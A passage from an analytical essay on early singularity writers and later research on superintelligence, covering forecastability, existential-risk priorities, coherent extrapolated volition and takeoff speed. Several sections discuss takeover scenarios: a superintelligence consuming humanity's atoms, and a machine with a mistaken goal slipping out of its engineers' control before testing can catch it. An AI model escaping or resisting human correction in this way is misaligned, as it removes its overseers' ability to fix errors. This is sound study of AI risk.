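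Even Yudkowsky made forecasts. *Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone or have only limited dealings with it, nearly all with a rough likelihood. Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to the idea that they would find our universe inhospitable and leave it. He gave a low one to a bargain in which superintelligences everywhere reserve a quintillionth of their capacity for the species that created them. He then reduced the fate of humanity to three questions: whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value human beings, and whether they would upgrade people by force. The main outcomes were these:

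- If they need atoms and do not value people, everyone dies.
- If they need atoms and do value people, human beings either become superintelligences or stay human, whichever is more efficient.
- If they value people and are willing to use force, everyone becomes superintelligent.
- If they value people and are not willing to use force, human beings live on in a simulated world until they choose to grow up.
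- If they neither need atoms nor value people, human beings probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are simply left alone.

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not have "the vaguest idea" how to answer the three questions. But by listing them he identified what someone would need to find out, and his rough likelihoods are predictions by Nielsen's standard. He made them less than two years after announcing that such discussion was futile.

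### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom thought people might be able to predict the world after the transition in much greater detail. Because people would build the first superintelligence or become it, they should be able to influence its values. He argued that a superintelligence would not change its most basic values, and that its technology would give it great power to shape the world to fit them. Someone who knew those values could therefore predict roughly how the world would turn out.

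Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each value defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events are on the track to an attractor, they continue until they reach it. He expected fairly few plausible attractors, because only values that many influential people held when the first superintelligence was created would be serious candidates. Under this hypothesis, a forecaster can use ordinary evidence to study what the human builders want, instead of trying to predict superhuman minds.

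Bostrom's own example, a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible, shows how much the hypothesis lets people predict. If they knew for certain that the first superintelligence had this aim, they could predict that it would gather matter and energy from an ever larger region and turn them into whatever produces the most pleasure, but not what that would look like. Suppose there is enough power to run either 100 small minds that each feel one unit of pleasure or a single giant mind. If the giant mind would feel 150 units, the superintelligence would fill the universe with giant minds, but if it would feel only 80, it would use small ones. Existing science cannot determine which figure is closer to the truth. Nor can anyone imagine how such extreme pleasure would feel, and Bostrom allowed that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

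In either case, forests, cities and human bodies would disappear unless they were the most efficient sources of pleasure. Anyone deciding whether to build such a machine would need to know this far more than the size of the minds or how the pleasure felt.

The hypothesis works best if a single set of values wins. Bostrom suspected there would not be several independent superintelligences, but if there were, they might bargain or fight, and the result might maximize nobody's values. In that case he would have relied on economics, since competing agents have to respond to costs and incentives whatever they want. The hypothesis also needs values that can be maximized. Someone who wants freedom, friendship and some wilderness has not said how much of one to give up for another.

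It also relies on the builders getting what they intended. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might accidentally acquire other values, but thought that this would take a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine anyone choosing to build it. Since engineers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, the builders' wishes are a weaker guide to the machine's values than he supposed. However, a mistake would not make the hypothesis false, because a machine with unintended values would still push the world towards its own attractor. Forecasters would then have to examine the machine as well as its makers.

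In 1998 Yudkowsky rejected the premise that values last. He thought the goals people programmed into a machine would almost certainly give way to better-reasoned ones as it became more intelligent. From 2001 he worked on giving AI good goals, which makes sense only if something like Bostrom's premise is true.

### Whether people could understand superhuman minds

Hanson objected to the goldfish analogy's assumption that no creature can comprehend a more intelligent one. He thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in general and minds that cannot. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems unable to understand anything abstractly. People can use language, logic and several sciences of the mind to describe minds very unlike their own. Even if the best account of a superhuman mind required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think people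 could not learn them. He added that a group can manage systems too complex for any one of its members.

Sullivan made a similar argument from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation another computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. Sullivan therefore compared the gap between humans and superhumans to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, about four thousand times as much. He saw no evidence of a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. He conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, but argued that all undamaged human beings and other sentient creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility".

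Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong" and answered with his complexity barrier. He imagined a computation that only a machine with at least 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce. A person with unlimited time and paper could simulate it one step at a time, but the human brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, so it could not represent what the whole process was doing. The person would understand the program no better than silicon atoms understand the chip they form. Yudkowsky added that a much shorter program might also be beyond human understanding if its parts interacted in too many ways for a human brain to form a useful summary of them.

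He was right that carrying out the steps of a process is different from understanding it, as in Searle's Chinese room. The numbers are less convincing. A state and a synapse are not comparable units, and people understand many systems with far more parts than the brain has synapses. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict much of its behaviour from its temperature and pressure. It is not known whether superhuman thinking has regularities of this kind. Yudkowsky was inclined to bet that the outward behaviour of superintelligences would follow a few simple rules. His final claim was about their internal processes, "if not necessarily the external goals".

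Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, argued that prediction could work without understanding. A butterfly has no concepts, but its inherited behaviour amounts to a model of the world in which any large animal is a possible threat. That model works well enough on people, since some of them catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without knowing anything about their thoughts. Finney thought people might likewise reach some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding how they think.

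Insects also illustrate the danger of relying on such a model. A cockroach that eats poisoned bait is following instincts that usually keep it alive. Those instincts suit the conditions its ancestors met. No human ancestor met a superintelligence, so people would have to rely on general reasoning, which Hanson thought set them apart from goldfish.

Vinge admitted in his replies that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition. He even described a superhuman mind that people might largely understand. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's but base its decisions on a vast amount of unconscious work, much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could follow its stated reasons without being able to check the work behind them.

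### What Vinge conceded and what survives

Vinge noted that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. The commentators of 1998 objected most often to the claim that the world after the transition would be unknowable. He fell back on what he called the mild form of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past. He still supported the strong form by intuition, but said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

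Vinge also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that a soft takeoff would give people time to act on their forecasts and correct them as new evidence came in.

Hanson was mostly satisfied. On the second day of the open debate, he wrote that Vinge did not literally mean that the later world was unknowable, though "for some reason" Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable" and thought the real disagreement was now about timing. Most thoughtful people, he thought, would grant that our descendants might become very hard to imagine if they went on improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge thought this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.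 Nine days later, Vinge wrote that his claim did not specify or restrict the form of the later world at all, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

Vinge did not hold to this concession. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Blaschke that the world after the transition was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In 2008 he told Orban that he favored the event horizon view more strongly than most people, but added that the point might be moot if people became smarter during the transition. He recalled meeting Moravec at a conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity", because the change would look smooth to anyone taking part in it, as Moravec meant to do ("I intend to ride that curve").

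Chislenko had made a similar point in 1998, when he proposed the name "Concept Horizon", since a horizon depends on where the observer stands. Vinge answered that a person who kept pace with the change might not be the same person at the end of it. He had told Kelly that a being a million times greater than you are now would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilized egg you came from. This is a serious worry about personal identity, but it does not make the later world unknowable to everyone who lives through the change.

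The idea that people cannot know what it is like to be a far greater mind holds almost entirely, since none of the critics showed how a person could imagine it. The idea that people cannot understand such minds holds in part, because some superhuman reasoning may be too intricate for any unaided person to follow, even if people can learn what it is for. The idea that people cannot predict events after the transition fails in its strong form. People can rule out some futures, work out what a given goal would lead a powerful machine to do, and judge some outcomes likelier than others. But they cannot expect to foresee particular inventions or institutions, and their forecasts will probably be worse than forecasts about ordinary progress. This conclusion is close to Vinge's mild claim, and it means people still know enough to have reasons for choosing one kind of superintelligence over another.

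## Why survival came first and the later world was left undescribed

The early writers said so little about the world they wanted partly because they thought it was unknowable, but they also had other reasons. Yudkowsky held that beliefs about the outcome should hardly change what anyone does beforehand, and he expected wiser minds to make the important choices. Bostrom argued that so much depends on avoiding disaster that other ways of improving the future should usually wait.

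### Whether beliefs about the outcome matter

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) compared three people with different expectations of the future. One expects rapid economic growth to end poverty and hunger. Another expects nanocomputers to replace the planet and every human to live as an upload in a private paradise. The third sees no point in predicting anything. He wrote that all three should calculate roughly the same "rational distribution of efforts".

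This works for these three people because, as Singularitarians, they all want greater-than-human intelligence and only have to decide how to bring it about. People who disagree about what makes the outcome good have to act differently. Suppose two donors each have a million dollars. One believes that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind, so this donor should spend the money on building one. The other believes that a machine will keep whatever goals its builders give it, so this donor should spend much of the money on choosing those goals well, even if this slows the work.

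Yudkowsky did hope that the later world would bring what he called Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and character for every human being. He accepted that superintelligences might have no reason to provide it.

### Leaving the choice to wiser minds

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman, a being more intelligent than humans, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". Failure was any event that sterilized the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. The plan covered software, funding and publicity, and proposed a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. An AI would then improve itself until it could decide what to do next.

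The *Principles* explain why Yudkowsky was willing to stop there. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and Yudkowsky thought he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered. A detailed design for the later world, written in 2000, would therefore contain mistakes that a wiser mind could avoid.

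This is a good reason to keep decisions open, but it supports handing them over only to a mind that is wiser about the things people care about. Yudkowsky's definition of success in 2000 did not require such a mind. It required only that intelligent life survive, so a machine that prevented nuclear war and then used humanity as raw material would meet it by surviving itself. He added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But he also wrote in the *Principles* that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might still share the goal of building one, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

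### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the survival-first view its best-known form. An existential risk, in his definition, threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such disasters into four kinds:

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. For example, people might ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a giant calculator.
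- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything beyond the human.
- In a shriek, a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A single uploaded person might take over the world and arrange it to suit himself.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses the things people value.

People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, which is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to try again. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such disasters.

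Bostrom therefore proposed a rule for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted this with maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can completely rule out extinction, so the worst result is the same whatever people do, and maximin implies that they should enjoy themselves while they can rather than try to improve their chances. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral objectives.

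### The rule in numbers

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) offers a simple model for testing the rule. Forethought is a research organization that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. In its model, the expected value of the future is roughly the product of two numbers:

*V* = *S* × *F*

*S* is the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, and *F* is the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve. A catastrophe counts as zero. Suppose that *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is 20 per cent, and that people can improve one or the other:

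| Change | Calculation | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% | |
| Raise survival to 90% | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% | 2 points |
| Raise the value of survival to 40% | 0.8 × 0.4 | 32% | 16 points |

In this case, improving the future that follows survival does eight times as much good as improving the chance of survival. Raising that future's value from 20 to 22.5 per cent would match the whole gain from better survival.

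Both results depend on further assumptions. The survival figure assumes that the additional futures saved are as good as the rest. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, points out that they may be worse, since a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly directed. The other figure assumes that people can tell which changes are improvements, that the changes will last, and that people can double the value. If the same effort could add either ten points of survival or two points of value, adding survival would be better.

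The starting figures matter just as much. Suppose the chance of survival is 10 per cent, and a surviving future would be 80 per cent as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Raising the chance of survival by ten points would double that to 16 per cent, while making the surviving future perfect would raise it only to 10. Yudkowsky's views were similar. He hoped for Apotheosis, but by 2004 he was writing that a badly designed AI would destroy the Earth, which was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces". It was reasonable for someone with those beliefs to put survival first.

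An average of 20 per cent can also describe two very different situations. In the first, one surviving future in five is nearly perfect and the other four are nearly worthless. The worthless ones are shrieks or whimpers, which Bostrom's rule already aims to prevent, and doubling the average would double the chance of an okay outcome. In the second, every surviving future is worth about a fifth of the best. If that counts as okay, the rule gives no reason to double that value. Maxipok therefore works well when futures are either very good or nearly worthless, but it can miss large improvements when their value varies by degree.

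### Whether people can steer without an aim

Vinge urged people to set good initial conditions, but nobody can tell which conditions are good without some idea of what they should lead to. Bostrom faced this difficulty in his own paper, where he conceded that unless we know what is "desirable", we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks.

Bostrom used delay as his example. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition in eighty years would count as an existential disaster unless medicine or freezing had preserved them, because nearly all of them would otherwise have died by then. If a desirable future does not have to include them, it might be worth waiting eighty years for greater safety. Bostrom called this a profound problem about value and did not try to resolve it, though the two answers lead to opposite advice about how fast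 to go.

Bostrom also had to describe a later world in some detail to explain how a whimper could happen. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that spent part of their resources on play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those that spent everything on growth, and the winners might not even be conscious. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies without such a tax would eventually outcompete it. He concluded that the only protection might be a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Anyone who accepts this argument has to think about world government and the value of play before the transition begins.

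How much detail people need depends on the disaster they want to prevent. They can try to prevent a bang knowing little more than that extinction would be bad, but to prevent a shriek or a whimper, they need to know which features of human life are worth keeping.

### Building the choice into the machine

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to avoid choosing the aim in advance by making the machine work it out. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The machine would similarly estimate what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed most strongly.

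Yudkowsky named three things that make such an estimate less reliable:

- Spread is the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable.
- Muddle is the extent to which they contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he or she is now.

He wanted all three to count more against commands to create something than against warnings not to destroy it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them.

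Two days later Yudkowsky had changed part of the plan. He now thought rules like these belonged to one possible later world and might not belong in the starting program, which he called the initial dynamic. The program's main task was to find out what people would want to replace it with. It could rewrite itself, write a constitution or a different kind of AI, or shut itself down. This would let humanity correct the builders' moral mistakes. A short list of principles could not do this, because it would leave out most of what people care about. For instance, a machine ordered to protect people from harm might take away their liberty.

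The proposal leaves the builders with fewer decisions, but still a good many. They need a working definition of volition before the machine can look for a better one, and Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. They also have to choose whose wishes to include. He chose everyone now living, and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He rejected a version that would give each person their own wish, because a collective process could later adopt an individual one, but not the reverse.

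A collective process can oppress a minority. Yudkowsky imagined that only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness, even after their values were extrapolated. The other four-fifths might then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but would not add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thought programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. He considered instead appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge would need some standard for an acceptable later world, and might mistake moral progress for horror. Yudkowsky wrote that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people.

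Yudkowsky tried to stop his readers from describing the result. On the SL4 list, anyone who wanted to argue about what the process would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He thought such arguments were fun and distracted people from the technical work. People could still point out problems for free, but his own example of the unfair majority shows how hard it is to find a problem without speculating about the outcome.

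### Early writers who described a later world

A few early writers did describe life after the transition. In *The Spike* (1997), Broderick treated very long life, nanotechnology and uploading as things that might happen to his readers. In the 1998 discussion he was amazed that many people denounced the prospect of "indefinitely extended and ceaselessly revised lives". Vinge agreed, and could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand. But to live for a million or a billion, he would have to become something much greater than he was, which raised his old question of whether he would still be the same person.

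Vinge's 1996 essay on bacteria and corporations, written for a British science-fiction convention, describes a world where that question has partly lost its meaning. He imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Minds would join to work on very complex problems, then break into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for work that needed mobility. Vinge was answering people who feared that superhuman minds would treat us as we treat animals, and he thought this world "need not be a cruel world".

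A company's knowledge can outlive it, but the comparison is less comforting when applied to people. When a company fails, its employees usually go home unharmed, because laws protect them and they have lives outside the firm. A mind that existed only as part of a network might have no such legal protection and no life outside the network, even if other minds kept its discoveries.

Yudkowsky took up a narrower question in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002): whether people who lived forever would run out of enjoyable things to do. If they did, survival would be worth less than it seems. He tried to show that at least one kind of fun, solving new and complex problems that break down into smaller ones, never runs out. A more intelligent mind gets bored with a given problem sooner. Someone who has mastered the ordinary Rubik's Cube may be excited by a four-dimensional version, but a superhuman mind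 would see only the same puzzle again. Greater intelligence also opens up new problems, though, and Yudkowsky thought their number grows exponentially as intelligence rises. He based this on the step from apes to humans and admitted that he had no mathematical proof.

Yudkowsky found kindness harder to preserve than puzzles. In a perfectly safe world, nobody could save a loved one's life. People could still help each other in games, for example by conquering a kingdom that a friend badly wanted to rule. For the help to matter, the friend might have to be unhappy without it, so a good world might need some carefully limited unhappiness. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was acceptable. His whole argument assumed that future minds would keep part of the human emotional make-up. He aimed only to show that one enjoyable endless life is conceivable, and he still thought it impossible to write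 a story about such a life that present-day readers would enjoy. He later replaced the page with a longer series on the website Less Wrong.

### The argument that survival is not enough

Bostrom took up similar questions at book length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumed that the transition had gone well and asked what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where machines do every useful task better than people. Even leisure would lose some of its point if a pill could replace exercise and a machine could put knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom suggested that what remained might include pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that people set themselves, as they do in games. Traditions could also supply a purpose, since a machine cannot honour a person's promise to a dead friend for them.

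*Deep Utopia* is about how people might live well after a successful transition. Other philosophers questioned whether avoiding disaster should come first. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted Bostrom's view that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But he argued that many kinds of action can affect that potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't show that reducing existential risk is the best of them.

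*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, illustrates this with a hypothetical choice about world government. Terrorists have biological weapons that give humanity a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Following Maxipok would still mean accepting the government, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential disaster.

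Bostrom had defended the idea of existential risk by saying that it is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three reasons for thinking that they do:

- Any reasonably good civilization might improve until it was close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.
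- There might be a low limit on how good a future can be, so that most surviving futures come close to it. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad one can be, so surviving futures could still differ enormously.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only a future devoted to it would be worth much. But different groups could divide up the stars. If half of them used their share in the best way, the future would have about half its possible value.

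The replies cast doubt on a sharp division between good and bad futures but do not disprove it. It is also unclear whether only catastrophes have lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored backups. If so, the first rules people give such systems might shape everything that follows.

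MacAskill puts the chance of survival this century above 80 per cent, and the value of the future after that below 10 per cent of the best possible future. At exactly those figures, removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points of expected value, while making every surviving future perfect would add 72, or 36 times as much. He admits that improving the future may be harder, so he claims only that it has roughly similar priority to ensuring survival. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series that this essay opens, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that a nearly perfect future is a narrow target, and that even a world like ours without its most obvious faults might fall far short. The 10 per cent figure rests on this argument and is much less certain than the arithmetic.

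Even MacAskill does not describe the best future. He thinks we have almost no idea what it would look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes that people aim for "viatopia", a state of society from which they could reach a very good future. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. His proposal again leaves the final choice to later and wiser minds, but it specifies the conditions in which they should choose, whereas *The Plan to Singularity* called for only one powerful transhuman.

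## How fast the transition would be

Leaving the largest decisions to later and wiser minds works only if people still have some control when those minds arrive, which depends partly on how fast the transition is. Suppose engineers give a machine a slightly wrong goal and need six weeks of testing to notice. If the machine takes ten years to go from human level to far beyond it (a soft takeoff), they can find the mistake, shut the machine down and try again. If it takes three days (a hard takeoff), the machine is out of their control before the tests can reveal the mistake, and an ordinary engineering error can become permanent. Vinge expected a hard takeoff, but in his 1998 answer to More he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for it.

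### The arguments for speed

Vinge compared how quickly nature and people solve problems. Natural selection takes generations to test a design because it depends on which animals live or die. People can imagine the results of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers can simulate results faster than brains can, and Vinge therefore expected them to speed up progress by a similar amount.

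Hanson doubted that faster processors mean faster progress. In the debate with Finney and colleagues, he pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that growth had hardly changed during the twentieth century while computers became enormously faster. Finney answered that computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double every two years, in step with hardware. That is growth of 41 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but much slower than the transition Vinge had imagined, which would remake the world in a month or two.

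Yudkowsky offered a more detailed mechanism, in which a "seed AI" starts well below human level but can rewrite itself. He described its growth in terms of its intelligence, its power (the hardware it runs on) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from that hardware). A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. The program stalls if the gains shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Otherwise, it keeps improving without human help and can eventually design better hardware as well.

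Yudkowsky expected the program to stall for a while when it could tune its existing parts but did not yet understand its own architecture. It would then improve in a "sharp snap upwards" that began below human level and quickly passed it. He expected this partly because a machine can combine human judgement with fast calculation. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have the results of a million moves a fraction of a second later. Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability. He also allowed that limited hardware might hold a program at human level for up to ten years.

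Kurzweil argued that the transition would be very fast by historical standards but not sudden. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he held that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress is exponential and the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any single technology levels off, but another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. He thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate (ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate). If he was right, people would see the transition coming for decades.

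The weakness of this law is that progress has no agreed unit, so the result depends on which curves one chooses. Chislenko warned in 1998 that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. He said they had plotted population and then energy use, and each had slowed down. They had then turned to expansion into space, and moved on to computer memory and speed before it could slow down. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people tend to do this, but thought there was an objective reason to single out computing, because powerful hardware might lead to superhuman intelligence.

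### How hard the next step is

Hanson thought that some people imagined an intelligence explosion as a single engineer who keeps redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Suppose that each 1 per cent gain takes a fixed amount of work, that the first takes a month, and that a mind 1 per cent more intelligent works 1 per cent faster. The second gain then takes 1/1.01 months, the third 1/1.01² months, and so on:

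1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101 months

The number of steps is infinite, but they all fit into 101 months, so intelligence grows without limit in that time.

Now suppose the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so that each step takes more work than the last. If each step is 1 per cent harder, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month and intelligence grows by 1 per cent a month. If each step is 2 per cent harder, the steps take longer and longer, and growth is roughly linear.

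| Extra work for each step | First doubling of intelligence | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| 2% | 100 months | 200 months | 400 months |

An explosion follows whenever the difficulty rises by less than 1 per cent a step. If it rises by half a per cent, all the steps fit into 202 months. Much of the dispute over takeoff speed concerns this rate of increase, and small differences in it have large effects.

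Hanson thought the difficulty of further improvement rises quickly. Students learn how to learn, but the benefit of more schooling eventually falls, because teachers cover the most valuable ideas first. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average intelligence test scores rose steadily through the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but the rise did not accelerate. The Flynn effect is weak evidence, because people with higher scores did not use their intelligence to redesign their brains.

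Computer engineering is a better test, since engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. Hanson observed that better tools had made engineers more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had also become harder. He asked the Extropians list whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues later estimated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

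This supports Hanson's claim about difficulty, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Over the same period the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, so each 1 per cent gain made the next one only about 0.2 per cent harder. Progress stayed steady because the researchers were human, and their number grew far more slowly than the chips improved. If the researchers had been programs whose output rose in proportion to the transistors they ran on, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply.

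Chislenko's other objection was that programs may not improve in proportion to their hardware. If people can model a small insect now and later have a million times more memory and speed, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Making them cleverer would take better design methods, which slow human beings would have to invent or which would have to evolve automatically.

Vinge raised a similar worry with "Murphy's Counterpoint", his rule that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of its hardware. Suppose a system that obeys this rule designs its own hardware, and doubles that hardware twice as often each time its effectiveness doubles. Its effectiveness then grows at a steady percentage rate, as in the middle row of the table, and never explodes. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 using the rule to explain why the Singularity had never come, with the Year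 2000 bug as the first famous failure in a long series.

Modern AI has partly followed Vinge's rule, because developers have often had to multiply the computing power used in training to get each equal gain. But they have also kept finding ways to get the same result with less computing power, and AI systems might speed up that search.

### Hanson's model of economic growth

The engineer in the example works alone on a single task. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for a whole economy to grow explosively. In his model, people divide capital, which includes skills and knowledge as well as machines, between making things to consume and making more capital. They invest more only if the return is high enough to make up for waiting and for risk. Combining his equations gives the return that the worst project anyone undertakes must offer:

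*A* = (*p* − *an*) / (*i* − *as*)

Here *A* is the total yearly return, including benefits to people other than the investor, and *s* is the share of capital that people invest. The rate at which people discount the future, *p*, is about 3 per cent a year, and population growth, *n*, was 1.4 per cent. Aversion to risk, *a*, is about 1. The investor's share of the return, *i*, is harder to measure, and Hanson somewhat arbitrarily set it at a half.

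In 1995 people invested about 34 per cent of capital in this sense. The formula gives a return of 10 per cent, and consumption per person grew by 2 per cent a year. If people invested 45 per cent, the return would have to be 32 per cent, and consumption per person would grow by 13 per cent a year. If they invested 49 per cent, the return would have to be 160 per cent, and consumption would grow by 77 per cent. Growth can therefore become very fast, but only if technology offers enormous returns even on the least promising investment that anyone makes.

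Hanson doubted that any single invention could bring the economy into the fast mode. Making some projects far more profitable is not enough, because investors race to start them early and waste the extra return. Very useful inventions also run into bottlenecks. For example, if generating electricity were free, consumers' bills would not fall by much, because most of the price was for delivery. He thought many technologies together might bring about the change in about 150 years.

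In a published comment on the paper, Bostrom pointed out that this date rested on three data points, plus one for 1750 that Hanson himself called very crude. He added that people might have invested more over time because investing had become less risky. Hanson accepted that his extrapolation was especially problematic. Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would be useful enough to meet Hanson's conditions. Hanson agreed that they could have very wide uses but was more sceptical that early breakthroughs would quickly lead to more advanced ones.

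The model also assumes that population grows slowly, which may not hold if companies can copy a mind that does a worker's job. Hanson later gave this possibility great weight. By 2008 he thought machines able to replace human workers might make the world economy double in weeks instead of years, and he objected less to the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario than to the idea that one small group could bring it about alone.

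### More's surge

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He conceded that all people have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind tends to get stuck at that level. But people cannot rewire their own brains, so their failure is weak evidence about a program that can read and rewrite its own code.

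More also argued that even a great leap in intelligence would change the world gradually, in "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, which work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they had to reorganize their work first.

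The need for experiments could greatly slow the self-improving engineer. Suppose each 1 per cent gain also needs a test that lasts a week, however clever the engineer is. It can then gain at most 1 per cent a week, so its intelligence takes at least 70 weeks to double, which is fast but not an explosion. The engineer could go faster by running many tests at once or replacing some of them with simulations. Researchers can do this much more easily in software than in medicine, where they may have to wait years to see whether a drug is safe. AI research might therefore speed up long before the rest of the economy.

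Benford similarly wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In the simplest equations, a frictionless swing pushed in time with its motion goes higher without limit, but a little friction stops the growth. He expected technical faults, power failures and the anger of people left behind to act like friction. Superhuman minds would still need the rest of humanity to get anything physical done.

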